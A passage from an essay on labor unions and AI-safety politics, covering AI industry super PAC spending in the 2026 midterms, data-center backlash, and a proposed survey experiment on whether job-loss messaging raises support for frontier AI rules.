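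Their focus groups also give a reason for caution. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat of job loss as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a danger SB 53 covers, did better than those about existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Campaigners who need Republican votes might therefore be more persuasive if they talk about bioweapons directly than if they start with jobs and hope that concern spreads to catastrophic risks.

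### AI and unions in the midterms

In April 2026 Shuler promised to make AI guardrails a key issue in the November elections, Ryan reported. There is little sign that unions did so. Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for ‘Many vs. Mighty’ Midterms* (2026) doesn't mention AI. It reports that union-backed candidates called for universal public health insurance, higher minimum pay, stronger rights for unions and immigrants, higher taxes on the rich, and an end to war. The United Auto Workers helped elect new Democratic senators in Michigan and Maine on such programs.

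That is one outlet's account, and AI may have come up in local campaigns. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor scholar at Cornell, told a Swedish magazine before the vote that how to respond to AI and data centers was one of the main questions facing the unions (Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026)). But no one seems to have described a race in which a union campaigned for limits on frontier AI.

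The AI industry was much more visible. Its money went mainly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

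The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, in June's Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want it.

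In November Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race, after spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss was not clearly a victory for AI regulation, because it was a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those with money from the side that wants more regulation.

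Some accounts also combine AI spending with the cryptocurrency industry's. About $170 million of the $250 million the two industries spent came from crypto, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White 2026). The crypto money includes $64 million spent in Ohio to stop Sherrod Brown, a longtime union ally, from returning to the Senate. Brown won, but his victory is evidence about crypto money rather than AI.

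Data centers affected votes more clearly than AI models did. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races, and voters approved almost every ballot measure against them. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll gave opponents of a local data center three possible reasons, and 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The list didn't include jobs or safety, so the poll can't rule them out as reasons, but a vote against a data center is poor evidence that the voter wants to regulate AI models.

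The industry did become more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". In his view, these complaints are part of a single backlash. If so, unions could help safety campaigners just by keeping AI unpopular, but lawmakers could still respond by passing a retraining law without requiring safety tests.

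### What nobody has measured

No published survey appears to have asked union members whether they would support a pause on frontier AI. The AFL-CIO's release has a few figures for union households, but these concern privacy and freedom at work. Members may support a pause more or less than their leaders do. Arria describes members objecting to union leaders who embrace AI, and such members might welcome a pause their leaders wouldn't endorse. Electricians who build data centers might oppose one even if their union stayed neutral. A survey of a thousand teachers and a thousand electricians would show how much their views differ.

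An experiment could directly test whether fear of job loss raises support for catastrophic-risk rules. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about job loss, catastrophe, both, or something unrelated. They would then ask whether people support specific laws, such as layoff notice, retraining, safety testing before release and a pause on AI training, and state what each would cost. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

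If the message about jobs raised support for testing or a pause, fear of job loss would be making people more open to wider limits on AI. If it raised support only for retraining and layoff notice, Leicht would probably be right. Comparing the group that read both messages with the group that read only about catastrophe would show whether a safety campaign gains support by also talking about job loss.

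Participants should also have to choose one law for Congress to pass first. A message about jobs could raise support for every law on the list and still move safety testing from second place to fourth. Ordinary approval questions would not show that drop in rank. The researchers should repeat the questions a few weeks later, because a change that disappears by then is unlikely to affect an election. They could also vary whether the message comes from a union leader or a scientist, and recruit enough union members to analyze separately.
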